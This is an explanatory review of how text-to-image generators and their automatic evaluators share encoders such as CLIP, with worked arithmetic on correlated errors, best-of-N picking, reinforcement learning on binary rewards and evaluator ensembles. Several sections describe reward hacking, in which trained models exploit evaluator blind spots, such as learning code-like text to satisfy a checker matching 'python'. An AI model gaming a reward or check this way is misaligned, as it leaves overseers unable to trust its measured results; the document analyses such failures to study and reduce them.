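# Shared blind spots of image generators and the evaluators built on the same encoders

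## How generators and evaluators come to share an encoder

A text-to-image generator is a model that draws an image from a written prompt. Checking by eye whether images match their prompts is slow and expensive, so the generator's makers and users leave most of the checking to a second model, an evaluator, which takes the prompt and the image and returns a score or a pass/fail result. Both models have to turn language into numbers, and they usually do this with an existing encoder, a pretrained network that turns text or images into vectors (lists of numbers). For several years, generators and evaluators often used the same encoder, OpenAI's CLIP.

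A generator and an evaluator that share an encoder can also share its faults. If the encoder gives "three cats" and "four cats" nearly the same vector, the generator may draw the wrong number of cats, and the evaluator may still score the image highly. A blind spot is a class of errors that an evaluator systematically fails to mark down. Whether the generator's failures fall inside the evaluator's blind spots has to be tested, and the first step is to identify which encoder each model uses.

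### CLIP and its similarity score

CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for text and one for images. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two together on 400 million image–caption pairs from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs (32,768 in their runs), computes a vector for every image and every caption, and compares all N × N combinations. The measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors: 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles. Training raises the similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. With $v_i$ for the vector of image i, $c_j$ for the vector of caption j and $\tau$ for a learned scaling constant, the loss is

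$$s_{ij} = \frac{\cos(v_i, c_j)}{\tau}, \qquad L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_i \left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}\right]$$

The first logarithm covers picking the right caption for an image, the second picking the right image for a caption.

Radford and colleagues first tried to make the model predict the exact words of each caption, but switched to matching whole captions with images because it was easier and trained far more efficiently. Matching only requires a caption's vector to be closer to its own image's vector than to those of the other images in the batch. A batch of random web pairs presumably rarely contains two scenes that differ only in left and right, so the loss does little to make the encoders preserve that difference.

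### How a prompt gets into a generator

Stable Diffusion, the best-known open family of generators, goes back to Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. In their design an autoencoder compresses each training image into a smaller array, the latent. Training mixes random noise into the latent, and a network has to predict that noise from the noisy latent $z_t$, the time step t and the encoded prompt $\tau_\theta(y)$:

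$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau_\theta(y)) \rVert^2\right]$$

To draw, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, and the autoencoder turns the result back into pixels.

The prompt enters the drawing network through cross-attention. Each position in the developing image produces a query vector, and each token (word or word piece) of the encoded prompt supplies a key and a value. The position then receives a blend of the values, weighted by how well its query matches each key. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes the output as linear combinations of the text vectors. The drawing network therefore receives only the encoder's vectors, so a distinction that the encoder has dropped does not reach it.

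Latent diffusion does not require CLIP. Rombach and colleagues trained their text encoder jointly with the diffusion model. The Stable Diffusion releases instead used pretrained CLIP encoders, which *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) describes for versions 1.5, 2 and XL.

Later generators use flow matching, where the network predicts a velocity that carries noise towards an image along a nearly straight path. The role of the text encoder stays the same. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) describes Stable Diffusion 3, which uses three frozen text encoders, two of the CLIP type and T5-XXL, a Google language model trained on text alone. The CLIP encoders produce a single summary vector of 2,048 numbers, which adjusts the network's layers and carries only coarse information about the prompt. The model also appends a sequence of 154 vectors,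 77 from the CLIP encoders and 77 from T5, to the sequence of image patches so that attention runs over both. FLUX.1, from Black Forest Labs, has a similar design. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (2025) describes blocks with separate weights for text and image tokens, joined by attention, followed by 38 blocks in which the two share weights.

### How an evaluator turns an encoder into a score

The simplest evaluator is CLIP itself. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, wanted to grade machine-written captions of photographs without human reference captions. They encoded the caption as c and the image as v and computed

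$$\text{CLIPScore}(c, v) = 2.5 \cdot \max(\cos(c, v), 0)$$

Hessel and colleagues multiplied the cosine by 2.5 because the values they observed ran from about 0 to 0.4, and they wanted a scale from 0 to 1. They designed the measure to grade captions against images, but other researchers used it to grade images against prompts. The version of CLIP that Hessel and colleagues chose reduces a prompt of any length to one vector of 512 numbers.

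Most other evaluators are built by training on top of an encoder. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao et al., 2026) surveys them. PickScore and HPSv2 are CLIP models fine-tuned on people's preferences between images. The LAION aesthetic score is a small network that predicts visual appeal from CLIP features. ImageReward starts from BLIP, a different image–text model, and combines image and text features through cross-attention before producing a score.

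Newer evaluators use a vision-language model (VLM), a language model that also takes images. *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical one, from Alibaba's Qwen series. A vision encoder cuts the image into patches and computes features, a small network converts the features into the language model's input format, and the language model processes them along with the text. VQAScore computes its score from the probability that such a model assigns to a particular answer. In *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2026) replaced the word-predicting output layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with one that outputs a score. They trained the resulting model, SpatialScore, on 80,000 image pairs in which one image breaks a spatial relation in the prompt.

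*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) runs an object detector over the image and applies rules to count the boxes and compare the positions of their centres. To check colour, it crops each object and passes the crop to CLIP, so even this detector-based evaluator relies partly on CLIP.

An evaluator is called a judge when it measures finished results, a picker when it selects among samples, and a reward model when its score drives training. One model can do all three. GenEval began as a benchmark, and later projects have trained generators on its score.

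A picker usually uses best-of-N sampling, in which the generator draws N images for one prompt and the picker keeps the one with the highest score. This leaves the generator unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning updates it to increase a reward. Tang and colleagues have their generator draw 24 images per prompt, score each one, subtract the group's mean and divide by its standard deviation. Training then makes above-average images more likely and below-average ones less likely, using only the top and bottom scorers to compute the update, while a penalty keeps the model near its starting point. Reward hacking occurs when the reward score rises but what its designers wanted it to measure does not rise to match, or falls. Both procedures favour images that the evaluator scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake.

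### What the main systems contain

The table lists the encoders in some widely used models. In CLIP names such as ViT-L/14, "L" (large) is the size of the image network and "14" is its patch width in pixels. OpenCLIP is an open re-creation of CLIP, and SigLIP is a CLIP-like model from Google. For FLUX.1, *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (2025) explains the two text encoders, and *Semantically Aligned Gradient-Driven Context-Preserving Image Editing* (2026) gives their exact versions. The entries for Stable Diffusion 3.5, Janus-Pro and the two Qwen generators come from their makers' own publications, which are Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 3.5* (2024), *Janus-Pro* (2025), *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) and *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026).

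| Model | Encoder inside | Described by |
|---|---|---|
| *Generators* | | |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | CLIP ViT-L | Podell and colleagues |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | OpenCLIP ViT-H | Podell and colleagues |
| Stable Diffusion XL | CLIP ViT-L and OpenCLIP ViT-bigG | Podell and colleagues |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | CLIP L/14, OpenCLIP bigG and T5-XXL | Stability AI |
| FLUX.1-dev | CLIP ViT-L/14 and T5-XXL | *Demystifying Flux Architecture* |
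| Janus-Pro | Its own language model for prompts; SigLIP only for images it has to interpret | *Janus-Pro* |
| Qwen-Image | Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | *Qwen-Image Technical Report* |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 | Qwen3-VL | *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* |
| *Evaluators* | | |
| CLIPScore | CLIP ViT-B/32 | Hessel and colleagues |
| PickScore, HPSv2 | CLIP, fine-tuned on preferences | Hong and colleagues |
| LAION aesthetic score | CLIP features | Hong and colleagues |
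| ImageReward | BLIP | Hong and colleagues |
| VQAScore | A vision-language model | Hong and colleagues |
| GenEval | Mask2Former detector; CLIP ViT-L/14 for colour | Ghosh and colleagues |
| SpatialScore | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned | Tang and colleagues |

Unlike the other generators, Janus-Pro is a unified model, in which one transformer both answers questions about images and generates them. Prompts go directly into that transformer, and a separate component converts images into the discrete codes the transformer uses to generate images.

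Image generators have come to rely less on CLIP for encoding text. Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2 and XL used only CLIP-type text encoders, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 added T5, and the Qwen generators have dropped CLIP as a text encoder. There was already a reason to move away from CLIP in 2022, when *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, Google's Imagen paper, compared models trained with T5-XXL and CLIP text encoders. The two did about equally well on CLIP score for ordinary captions, but people preferred the T5 version in all 11 categories of DrawBench, a set of harder prompts. CLIP score seems to have missed what T5 added, but the comparison doesn't settle this because the CLIP scores and the human preferences came from different prompts.

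Switching to a newer text encoder does not always improve a generator. *Mamoda2.5* (2026) reports a controlled test of four generators trained from scratch on the same data. They differed only in their text encoder, either the text-only umT5 or the vision-language model (VLM) Qwen3-VL-8B, and in how the text entered the generator. With cross-attention, the VLM scored lower than umT5 on GenEval (65.52 against 67.30). When the text joined the image sequence, the VLM scored higher, by just over half a point. The training captions can matter more than either choice. In the Stable Diffusion 3 experiments, replacing half of the original captions with ones written by a VLM raised GenEval's position score from 6.5% to 18% and its counting score from 33% to 42%. The text encoders were frozen throughout, so they had already been passing on some information about position and number that the generator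 had not learned to use. The survey *Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024) similarly recommends analysing the encoder, the adapter behind it and the generator's capacity separately.

Some evaluators, including HPSv3, UnifiedReward and SpatialScore, now have VLM backbones, but several of the reinforcement-learning projects that Hong and colleagues list still train on HPSv2.1, PickScore or plain CLIP. A generator with no CLIP text encoder can therefore still learn from a CLIP reward in 2026. The two models then have less in common, but the reward model still has its own blind spots.

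Newer generators and evaluators also overlap, but through a different model. Qwen2.5-VL encodes the prompts for Qwen-Image and is also the backbone of SpatialScore, whose test set includes images that Qwen-Image generated. The Qwen-Image team also used a Qwen2.5-VL captioner to describe training images, and used Chinese CLIP and SigLIP 2 to filter captions that came from websites. For Qwen-Image-2.0, the team added a language model that rewrites users' prompts, and trained it partly on scores from a multimodal language model that is given the resulting images.

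### Four degrees of sharing

"The same encoder" can mean several things, and they differ in how much common error one should expect.

A generator and its evaluator are most closely tied when they share the same encoder weights. Stable Diffusion 1.5 encodes its prompts with the text half of CLIP ViT-L/14, and GenEval checks the colours in its images with both halves of the same model. Rambhatla and Misra (2023), in *SelfEval*, warn that scoring a generator with the CLIP model it was trained on biases the result. In a more extreme case, *DiT-Reward* (2026) describes a reward model made from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large itself, using its image-generating network and all three frozen text encoders.

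Models in the same family have different weights but come from the same developers and are trained in much the same way. For example, CLIPScore uses CLIP ViT-B/32 and Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses CLIP ViT-L/14, which differ in size but were trained on the same 400 million image-text pairs with the same loss.

Similar training data can link models from different makers. OpenCLIP has its own weights but is often trained on LAION-2B. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) points out that OpenAI's CLIP was used to filter this dataset's two billion image–caption pairs. Pairs that CLIP scored as poor matches were excluded. Stable Diffusion 2 has an OpenCLIP encoder, so when CLIPScore grades its images, the generator and evaluator may share some of the same gaps.

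The loosest tie between a generator and an evaluator is a shared training method. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the vision encoder of Qwen2.5-VL began with CLIP-style training, and its makers then trained the whole model on questions about images. A Qwen2.5-VL judge and Stable Diffusion 1.5 therefore have CLIP-style training in common but share no weights.

The cases are ordered by how likely shared errors seem, but the amount of shared error in each still has to be measured. Further training can make two models behave differently even when they start from identical weights. On Tang and colleagues' test of spatial relations, Qwen2.5-VL-7B before fine-tuning picked the correct image in 60% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. SpatialScore, the fine-tuned version of the same model, picked it in 96%.

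### One prompt through both models

Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses the CLIP text encoder to turn a prompt into a sequence of vectors. If the vectors for "a cup left of a plate, no spoon" are much like those for "a cup right of a plate, spoon", cross-attention steers parts of the image towards a cup, a plate and, because the word is in the prompt, a spoon. The cup is about equally likely to appear on either side of the plate, so the image could show it on the right, with a spoon beside it.

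CLIPScore encodes the prompt again, using a text encoder closely related to the generator's. If that encoder has the same weakness, the prompt's vector will lie near those of images showing cups, plates and spoons in any arrangement. With hypothetical cosine similarities of 0.31 for this image and 0.30 for a correct one, the scores would be 0.775 and 0.75, so best-of-N selection would keep the wrong image. The shared error arises when the text is encoded, before either model processes any pixels. CLIP's image encoder could add another error, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 doesn't contain that encoder, so the error would occur only in the evaluator.

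A detector-based judge catches the misplaced cup by comparing the bounding boxes, but only if its detector has a category for plates. GenEval's detector covers the 80 object types in the COCO dataset, which don't include plates. None of GenEval's six tasks tests whether an object is absent, so GenEval won't flag the spoon unless somebody writes a rule for it.

When Qwen-Image generates an image and Qwen2.5-VL judges it, the same language model processes the prompt both times, so a mistake over "no spoon" could occur twice. A judge that is asked whether the image matches the whole prompt must handle the negation again. If it is asked only whether the image contains a spoon, and ordinary code counts "yes" as a failure, the judge is never given the word "no". It can still be wrong about whether there is a spoon, but that depends largely on the vision encoder, which Qwen-Image does not use when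 it generates an image from text alone.

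## The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose that 40% of a generator's images are wrong and that its evaluator, averaged over prompts, passes 35% of wrong images. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate that 14% of all images are wrong and go unnoticed. This estimate is too low if the evaluator misses a larger share of errors on the prompts where the generator fails most often, and a shared encoder is a reason to expect that it does.

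### Undetected errors

Write g(x) for the generator's error rate on prompt x, meaning the share of its images for that prompt that are wrong. Write m(x) for the evaluator's miss rate, the share of those wrong images that it passes. A share g(x)m(x) of the images for prompt x is then both wrong and undetected. Averaging over prompts and applying the definition of covariance gives

$$E[g\,m] = E[g]\,E[m] + \mathrm{Cov}(g, m)$$

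The first term is the simple product. The covariance is positive when g and m tend to be high on the same prompts, and negative when the evaluator tends to do worst on the prompts the generator handles best.

Suppose half the prompts in a set are easy and half are hard. On the easy half, the generator errs 10% of the time and the evaluator misses 10% of the errors. On the hard half, the rates are 70% and 60%. Undetected errors then make up 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 21.5% of all images, and nearly all of them come from the hard half. Multiplying the average rates, 40% and 35%, would give only 14%. If the evaluator's two miss rates were swapped, its average would still be 35%, but undetected errors would fall to 6.5% of all images. Users therefore learn little from an evaluator's average miss rate unless it is broken down by kind of prompt.

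Software engineers have used the same reasoning for decades. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modelled programs that separate teams write to one specification. Such programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, because some inputs are hard for every team. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extended the model to teams that use different methods, which makes joint failures rarer. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) applied the reasoning to checking programs in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*. If a method misses fault i with probability A(i), two separate runs of it both miss a random fault with probability E[A²]. This is never below (E[A])², the probability if the misses were independent, because the difference is the variance of A. Running one check twice therefore never does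 better than independence would predict. Two different checks can do better if the faults that one tends to miss are easy for the other to catch.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies the identity to generative models that write software and then check it. Ghanem argues that shared training data and shared weights raise the covariance, because a verifier similar to the builder tends to treat the patterns the builder tends to produce as normal. A corresponding argument applies to image generators and evaluators that share an encoder. If the encoder gives "left of" and "right of" nearly the same vector, g and m both rise on prompts about position.

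The identity needs no assumption if m(x) is estimated from the generator's own wrong images. Often it is estimated from other data, such as another generator's mistakes or captions that a researcher has altered, which requires assuming that all wrong images for a prompt are equally easy to catch. That assumption is doubtful for images. Given the prompt "three cats", one generator may draw four cats and another three dogs, and an evaluator that cannot count would catch only the dogs. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested the assumption on medical questions about images, with six models that each judged wrong answers from all six. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how hard each model's errors were to detect, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the judge had produced it.

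### Keeping only the images that pass

Suppose that the evaluator in the example that is weak on hard prompts now serves as a picker, and that it passes 95% of correct images. Of 1,000 images for hard prompts, 300 are correct and 700 are wrong. The evaluator passes 285 of the correct images and 420 of the wrong ones, 705 in total. Discarding the other 295 raises the pass rate from 70.5% to 100%, but raises the share of correct images only from 30% to about 40% (285/705).

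Drawing more images does not raise this limit. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact formula for a picker that chooses at random among the accepted samples. With a for the chance that a sample is correct and accepted, and s for the chance that it is accepted at all, the chance of delivering a correct sample after N draws is

$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1 - (1-s)^N\right)$$

The bracket is the chance that at least one sample passes, and a/s is the share of passing samples that are correct. With a = 0.285 and s = 0.705, the result is 28.5% for one draw (some draws deliver nothing), 36.9% for two, and 40.1% for four, then levels off at 40.4%. By 16 draws, the batch has a 99.7% chance of containing a correct image, but the picker cannot tell it from the wrong ones that also passed.

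Iyengar points to the same gap in language models. Repeated sampling from a small model produced at least one right answer for 98% of a set of mathematics problems, but the share that majority voting got right stayed near 43%. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) had already modelled resampling with an imperfect checker on a mix of easy and hard tasks.

The limit drops quickly as prompts get harder. If only 1% of the images for a prompt are correct and the evaluator still misses 60% of errors, more than 98% of the passing images are wrong. A pass is therefore weaker evidence of a correct image when the prompt needs a long search. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found the same pattern in mathematical reasoning, where human experts were more likely to judge the passing answers wrong when the first one appeared only after many attempts.

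The table applies the limit to both halves of the example, with as many draws per prompt as needed. Each of the three evaluators misses 35% of errors on average across prompts and passes 95% of correct images. Without selection, 60% of the images would be correct.

| Where the evaluator is weak | Miss rate on easy half | Miss rate on hard half | Undetected errors before selection | Correct images after selection |
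|---|---|---|---|---|
| On hard prompts | 10% | 60% | 21.5% | 69.6% |
| Equally on both | 35% | 35% | 14.0% | 74.9% |
| On easy prompts | 60% | 10% | 6.5% | 86.9% |

The error rate depends on which images are counted. In the first row, 27.4% of all passing images are wrong, compared with 30.4% of the images users receive. Easy prompts produce more passing images and so weigh more in the first number, while the second counts one image per prompt. *Calibrate What You SHIP* (2026) calls this effect prompt reweighting and distinguishes it from a second effect, in which a search changes which image a given prompt delivers. It concludes that a threshold calibrated on single images does not necessarily control the error rate of the images a search delivers.

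The second effect matters most for pickers that use a graded score, as best-of-N usually does. Iyengar shows that as N grows, the result comes to depend only on the share of images at the very top of the score range that are correct. That share can be higher or lower than the average among passing images. Suppose that on the hard half, 1% of correct images and 2% of wrong images reach the top scores. The top scorers then include 3 correct images for every 14 wrong ones, so with enough draws best-of-N delivers a correct image about 18% of the time, less than the 30% from picking at random. *Flash-BoN* (2026) gives a real example, in which selection by ImageReward chose an image with a banana for the prompt "a plate without a banana but with two apples". That image also got the highest ImageReward score of all the selected images.

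The formula assumes that the draws for a prompt are independent. This holds for images generated from separate random seeds, but not for methods that rewrite the prompt or refine an image in response to earlier scores, because each new candidate then depends on what the evaluator has already scored highly.

### Training on a pass/fail reward

Best-of-N costs N images every time, while reinforcement learning costs its effort once, during training. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, analyses the case where the reward v(y) is 1 if output y passes and 0 if it fails. Training looks for a distribution q over outputs that maximises

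$$E_q[v] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,a)$$

Here a is the base model, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution lies from another), and β sets how strongly the penalty holds q near a. The best possible q is

$$q(y) \propto a(y)\,e^{v(y)/\beta}$$

Training multiplies the weight of every passing output by the same factor, e^{1/β}. In the hard half of the example, the passing images therefore keep their ratio of 420 wrong to 285 correct at any β. At β = 0.5 the factor is about 7.4, so 94.6% of images pass and 38.5% are correct. As β goes to zero, the pass rate approaches 100% and the share of correct images approaches 40.4%, the same limit as for resampling. Dymetman calls the limiting distribution the filtered model because it is the base model with the failing outputs removed.

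Real image generators may not reach this distribution. *Adjoint Matching* (2024) showed that the obvious way of adding a KL penalty when fine-tuning diffusion and flow models does not produce it. The finished image still depends on the noise it started from, which biases the result. A particular noise schedule during fine-tuning, which the paper calls memoryless, removes the bias. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) also treats that schedule as sufficient.

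Training also does not always keep a model within what its base model already draws. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a version trained on the GenEval reward. With 128 tries per prompt, the trained model solved 20 prompts that the base model never solved, and the base model solved 3 that the trained one did not. With 1,024 tries, the base model solved half of those 20. Most of the gain thus came from making rare successes common, as reweighting does, but some of it may have come from going beyond the base model's range.

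Training on this reward can also lower correctness without lowering the reward. A generator that always draws the same wrong image gets full reward if that image passes, just as the filtered model does. The KL penalty is meant to rule out such solutions, but Dymetman argues that it may fail when the network cannot represent the filtered model exactly, as is usually the case, because lowering β then tends to push training towards a few passing outputs. If those outputs are wrong, correctness can fall below the original 30% while the pass rate rises to 100%. A graded reward strengthens this tendency. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) derives, for image generators, that if one image has a higher reward than all others, the ideal policy puts all its probability on that image as the penalty vanishes.

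The calculation also treats the miss rate as fixed, but training changes which errors the generator makes. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained language models on arithmetic with a perfect checker and then broke the checker in controlled ways. Moderate random error slowed learning but had little effect on the final result. When the checker accepted any answer close to the right one, its miss rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50, and progress stalled because almost every answer earned the reward. When it accepted any output containing the word "python", one model learned to write code-like text ending in an arbitrary number, and its accuracy collapsed. The initial error rate did not predict the outcome. One lopsided error pattern caused collapse, while a symmetric version with a higher error rate caused only a plateau.

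*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews many such experiments and also concludes that the harm from a checker's error depends less on how often it occurs than on whether training can find and reproduce it. The review finds strong evidence for this only in a narrow set of settings. An evaluator that ignores position looks like a bad case by this criterion, because the generator already puts the cup on the wrong side in many of its samples and doesn't have to discover an unusual trick.

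### Adding a second evaluator

An obvious remedy is to have a second evaluator check the first. It helps only with errors that it catches and the first one misses. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two miss rates on the same set of wrong images, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. False agreement, the event that both pass the same wrong image, then has the probability

$$FA = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1 p_2\,(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

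Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula for language models that judge whether claims are true. The two miss rates alone already confine false agreement to a range, known as the Fréchet bounds:

$$\max(0,\; p_1 + p_2 - 1) \;\le\; FA \;\le\; \min(p_1, p_2)$$

At the upper end, the weaker evaluator misses everything the better one misses. Gorbett and colleagues measure the value of the second opinion as C = 1 − FA/min(p₁, p₂), the share of the better evaluator's misses that the other exposes by disagreeing.

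Suppose two evaluators miss 30% and 20% of wrong images (p₁ = 0.30, p₂ = 0.20). If their misses are independent (ρ = 0), both pass 6% of wrong images, and disagreement exposes 70% of the better evaluator's misses. If ρ = 0.5, both pass 15%, and disagreement exposes only 24% of those misses. The bounds allow the share that both pass to be anywhere from 0 to 20%. At these miss rates ρ cannot exceed about 0.76, so a correlation of 0.5 is closer to the worst case than it would be if ρ could reach 1.

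Lowering the correlation helps little if the new evaluator misses many more wrong images. Suppose a very different model replaces the second evaluator, so that ρ falls from 0.5 to 0.1, but the new model misses 40% of wrong images instead of 20%. False agreement is then 14%, hardly better than before. Gorbett and colleagues found a similarly weak link between error correlation and false agreement among 15 language models. In one of their tests, pairing models from different families cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

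Two evaluators' misses can correlate even if the evaluators are unrelated. Suppose that two unrelated evaluators each miss 10% of the errors on easy prompts and 60% on hard ones, and that their misses are independent for any given prompt. If a test set's wrong images are split equally between easy and hard prompts, both evaluators miss 18.5% of them, compared with 12.25% if their misses were independent across the whole set. The resulting correlation of 0.27 comes entirely from the difference in prompt difficulty. A correlation between two image evaluators therefore does not prove that a shared encoder caused it. Showing that requires comparing pairs with and without a common encoder on prompts of similar difficulty.

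A third, fourth and fifth check bring diminishing returns. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) studies outputs that must pass every check in a series. Each check removes the errors that are easy to catch, so later checks face mostly errors that this kind of checker tends to miss. In Han's worked case, half of the outputs are correct before checking, each check misses 30% of errors, and the verdicts of any two checks on a wrong output correlate at 0.3. Among outputs that pass all five checks, 4.7% are wrong, compared with about 0.2% if the checks were independent.

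Errors that pass every check limit how much additional checks can help. Suppose that 30% of images are correct, as in the hard half of the running example, and that a fifth of the wrong ones fool every evaluator in a family. Even if the evaluators reject no correct images, adding more from that family cannot raise the share of accepted images that are correct above 0.30/(0.30 + 0.70 × 0.2), or 68%. Han shows that when evaluators do reject some correct images, further checks can lower the share of correct outputs. Han recommends changing the model family, or the kind of evidence the check uses, before adding more checks.

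### Averaging a group of evaluators

Evaluators that give graded scores can also be averaged, and the result depends on what kind of error they make. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put the scores of J evaluators on a common scale and split each one into parts. In the simplest version, evaluator j gives an image the score

$$r_j = q + b_j + c + u_j$$

Here q is the image's true quality, and b_j is an offset that evaluator j adds to every image for that prompt, which has no effect on which image wins. The last two parts vary from image to image. The common-mode error c is the same for all evaluators, and the individual error u_j belongs to evaluator j alone. If these errors are independent of one another and the u_j all have the same variance, the error of the average score has the variance

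$$\mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}$$

Averaging evaluators' scores shrinks the individual part of their errors towards zero but leaves the common part unchanged. Suppose each evaluator's error has variance 1, half of it common. Averaging four evaluators reduces the variance to 0.625, equivalent to averaging 1.6 fully independent evaluators, and averaging an unlimited number would reduce it only to 0.5. Disagreement within the group reflects only the individual part. If every evaluator gives a high score to an image with a cup on the wrong side of the plate, the mistake can't be detected from their scores without an outside measure of quality.

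The next question is how much a search can exploit the error that remains. Let z_k be the error of the average score on candidate k, and suppose a picker takes the best of K candidates. Afrin and Shihab assume that the errors are sub-Gaussian, meaning that large errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution of variance v. Then, for any λ > 0,

$$E\left[\max_k z_k\right] \le \frac{1}{\lambda}\log\sum_{k=1}^{K} E\left[e^{\lambda z_k}\right] \le \frac{\log K}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda v}{2}$$

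The first step holds because the largest of K positive numbers is at most their sum, and the second uses the assumption. Choosing the λ that minimizes the right side gives the bound √(2v log K). On average, the selected image's score therefore overstates its quality by at most this bound, apart from the constant offset, and its true quality falls below that of the best of the K images by at most twice the bound.

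With the four evaluators above (v = 0.625), the bound on overstatement is 1.86 for 16 candidate images and 2.63 for 256, in units of a single evaluator's standard error. Having 16 times as many images therefore raises the bound by 41%. With an unlimited number of evaluators, the bound for 16 images would fall only to 1.67, because adding evaluators does not remove the errors they all share.

These figures are upper bounds, and actual losses can be far smaller. When Afrin and Shihab simulated normally distributed errors in 120 settings, the overstatement never exceeded 56% of its bound, and the quality loss never exceeded 12% of its bound. For independent normal errors, the largest error among the K candidates grows like √(log K), but the selected image's error and the quality lost may not grow at the same rate.

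For images, the assumption about large errors is the doubtful one. A blind spot may produce no error on most images and a big one on a few. Suppose that 1% of the images for a prompt contain a feature that raises every evaluator's score by one point without making the image better. The variance of this error is only about 0.01, and using it as v gives a bound of 0.33 for 256 candidates. But at least one of 256 images will have the feature 92% of the time, so the largest error averages about 0.9. The theorem still holds, because it requires a v that covers the tail, and the measured variance is too small for that. Estimating v from the spread of scores on ordinary images can therefore badly underestimate the largest error a search will find. The proof also covers searches that adapt as they go, provided that the errors stay within the same limits at every step. That condition can fail when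 a generator keeps training against the evaluators, so the proof does not cover that case.

For training there is a separate result about where an ensemble leads. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, consider reward models r₁, …, rₙ that are independent draws from one distribution, for instance separate training runs of one recipe. As n grows, their average approaches the mean reward of that distribution, r̄. The true quality that the trained model reaches then approaches what training on r̄ itself would give, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If r̄ equals the true reward, the ensemble solves the problem. If the reward models share a bias, the ensemble converges to the policy that the bias prefers:

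$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\bar r(y)/\lambda}$$

Here λ is the weight of the KL penalty. Suppose 70% of the base model's images for "a cup left of a plate, no spoon" contain a spoon, and the reward models' average score is 0.2 higher for images with a spoon than for those without. With λ = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a spoon by e², about 7.4, and the share of images with a spoon rises to about 95%. Adding more reward models of the same kind only makes that outcome more certain.

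The theorem requires bounded rewards, and it assumes that training reaches the ideal policy, which for diffusion and flow models depends on the noise schedule. It also requires the reward models to be independent draws from a single distribution. Several fine-tuned copies of one CLIP model nearly meet this requirement, and their mean reward r̄ includes CLIP's errors about spoons and negation. A panel that combines PickScore, ImageReward and a detector does not meet it, because its members have different biases. Adding the detector changes the mean reward, which adding another copy of PickScore would hardly do.

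## What CLIP-type encoders register of number, position and negation

How much error two evaluators share depends on which distinctions their common encoder loses. Researchers usually test an encoder without a generator, by giving it real photographs with several captions each and counting how often the correct caption gets the highest cosine similarity. With k captions, guessing succeeds 1/k of the time. CLIPScore uses the same kind of score. Researchers also train a small classifier, called a probe, on the encoder's frozen vectors to find out whether they contain the relevant information at all. On number, position and negation, CLIP-type encoders do much worse in caption matching than in probe tests.

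### Number

*Can CLIP Count Stars?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared 25 number words, from zero to one hundred, with the words "fewer" and "more" in nine of OpenAI's CLIP models. Similarity to "more" did not rise steadily with the number, and "zero" was highly similar to both words. In all nine models, similarity rose and fell at much the same number words, which suggests an error common to the whole family. Images with different numbers of circles also got similar vectors. The word comparison was a weak test of counting, though, because an encoder could tell three from four without placing "three" nearer to "fewer".

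Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested counting more directly in *NumerosityVLM*. They generated 10,800 images of apples, butterflies or human figures on a white background, using twelve counts between 1 and 100. CLIP ViT-B/32 picked the right count 20.4% of the time, compared with 8.3% for guessing. LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model with a ViT-L/14 vision encoder, scored 27.2%, and the newer Qwen3-VL-8B scored 84.0%. The weak models tended to repeat a few numbers whatever the image showed.

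In one set of images, Fu and colleagues kept the total area of the objects constant so that a model could not use it to infer how many there were. The average score of the three weakest models, including CLIP, nevertheless rose from 20% to 32%. These models may have been using the size of each object instead, since the objects had to shrink as the count grew.

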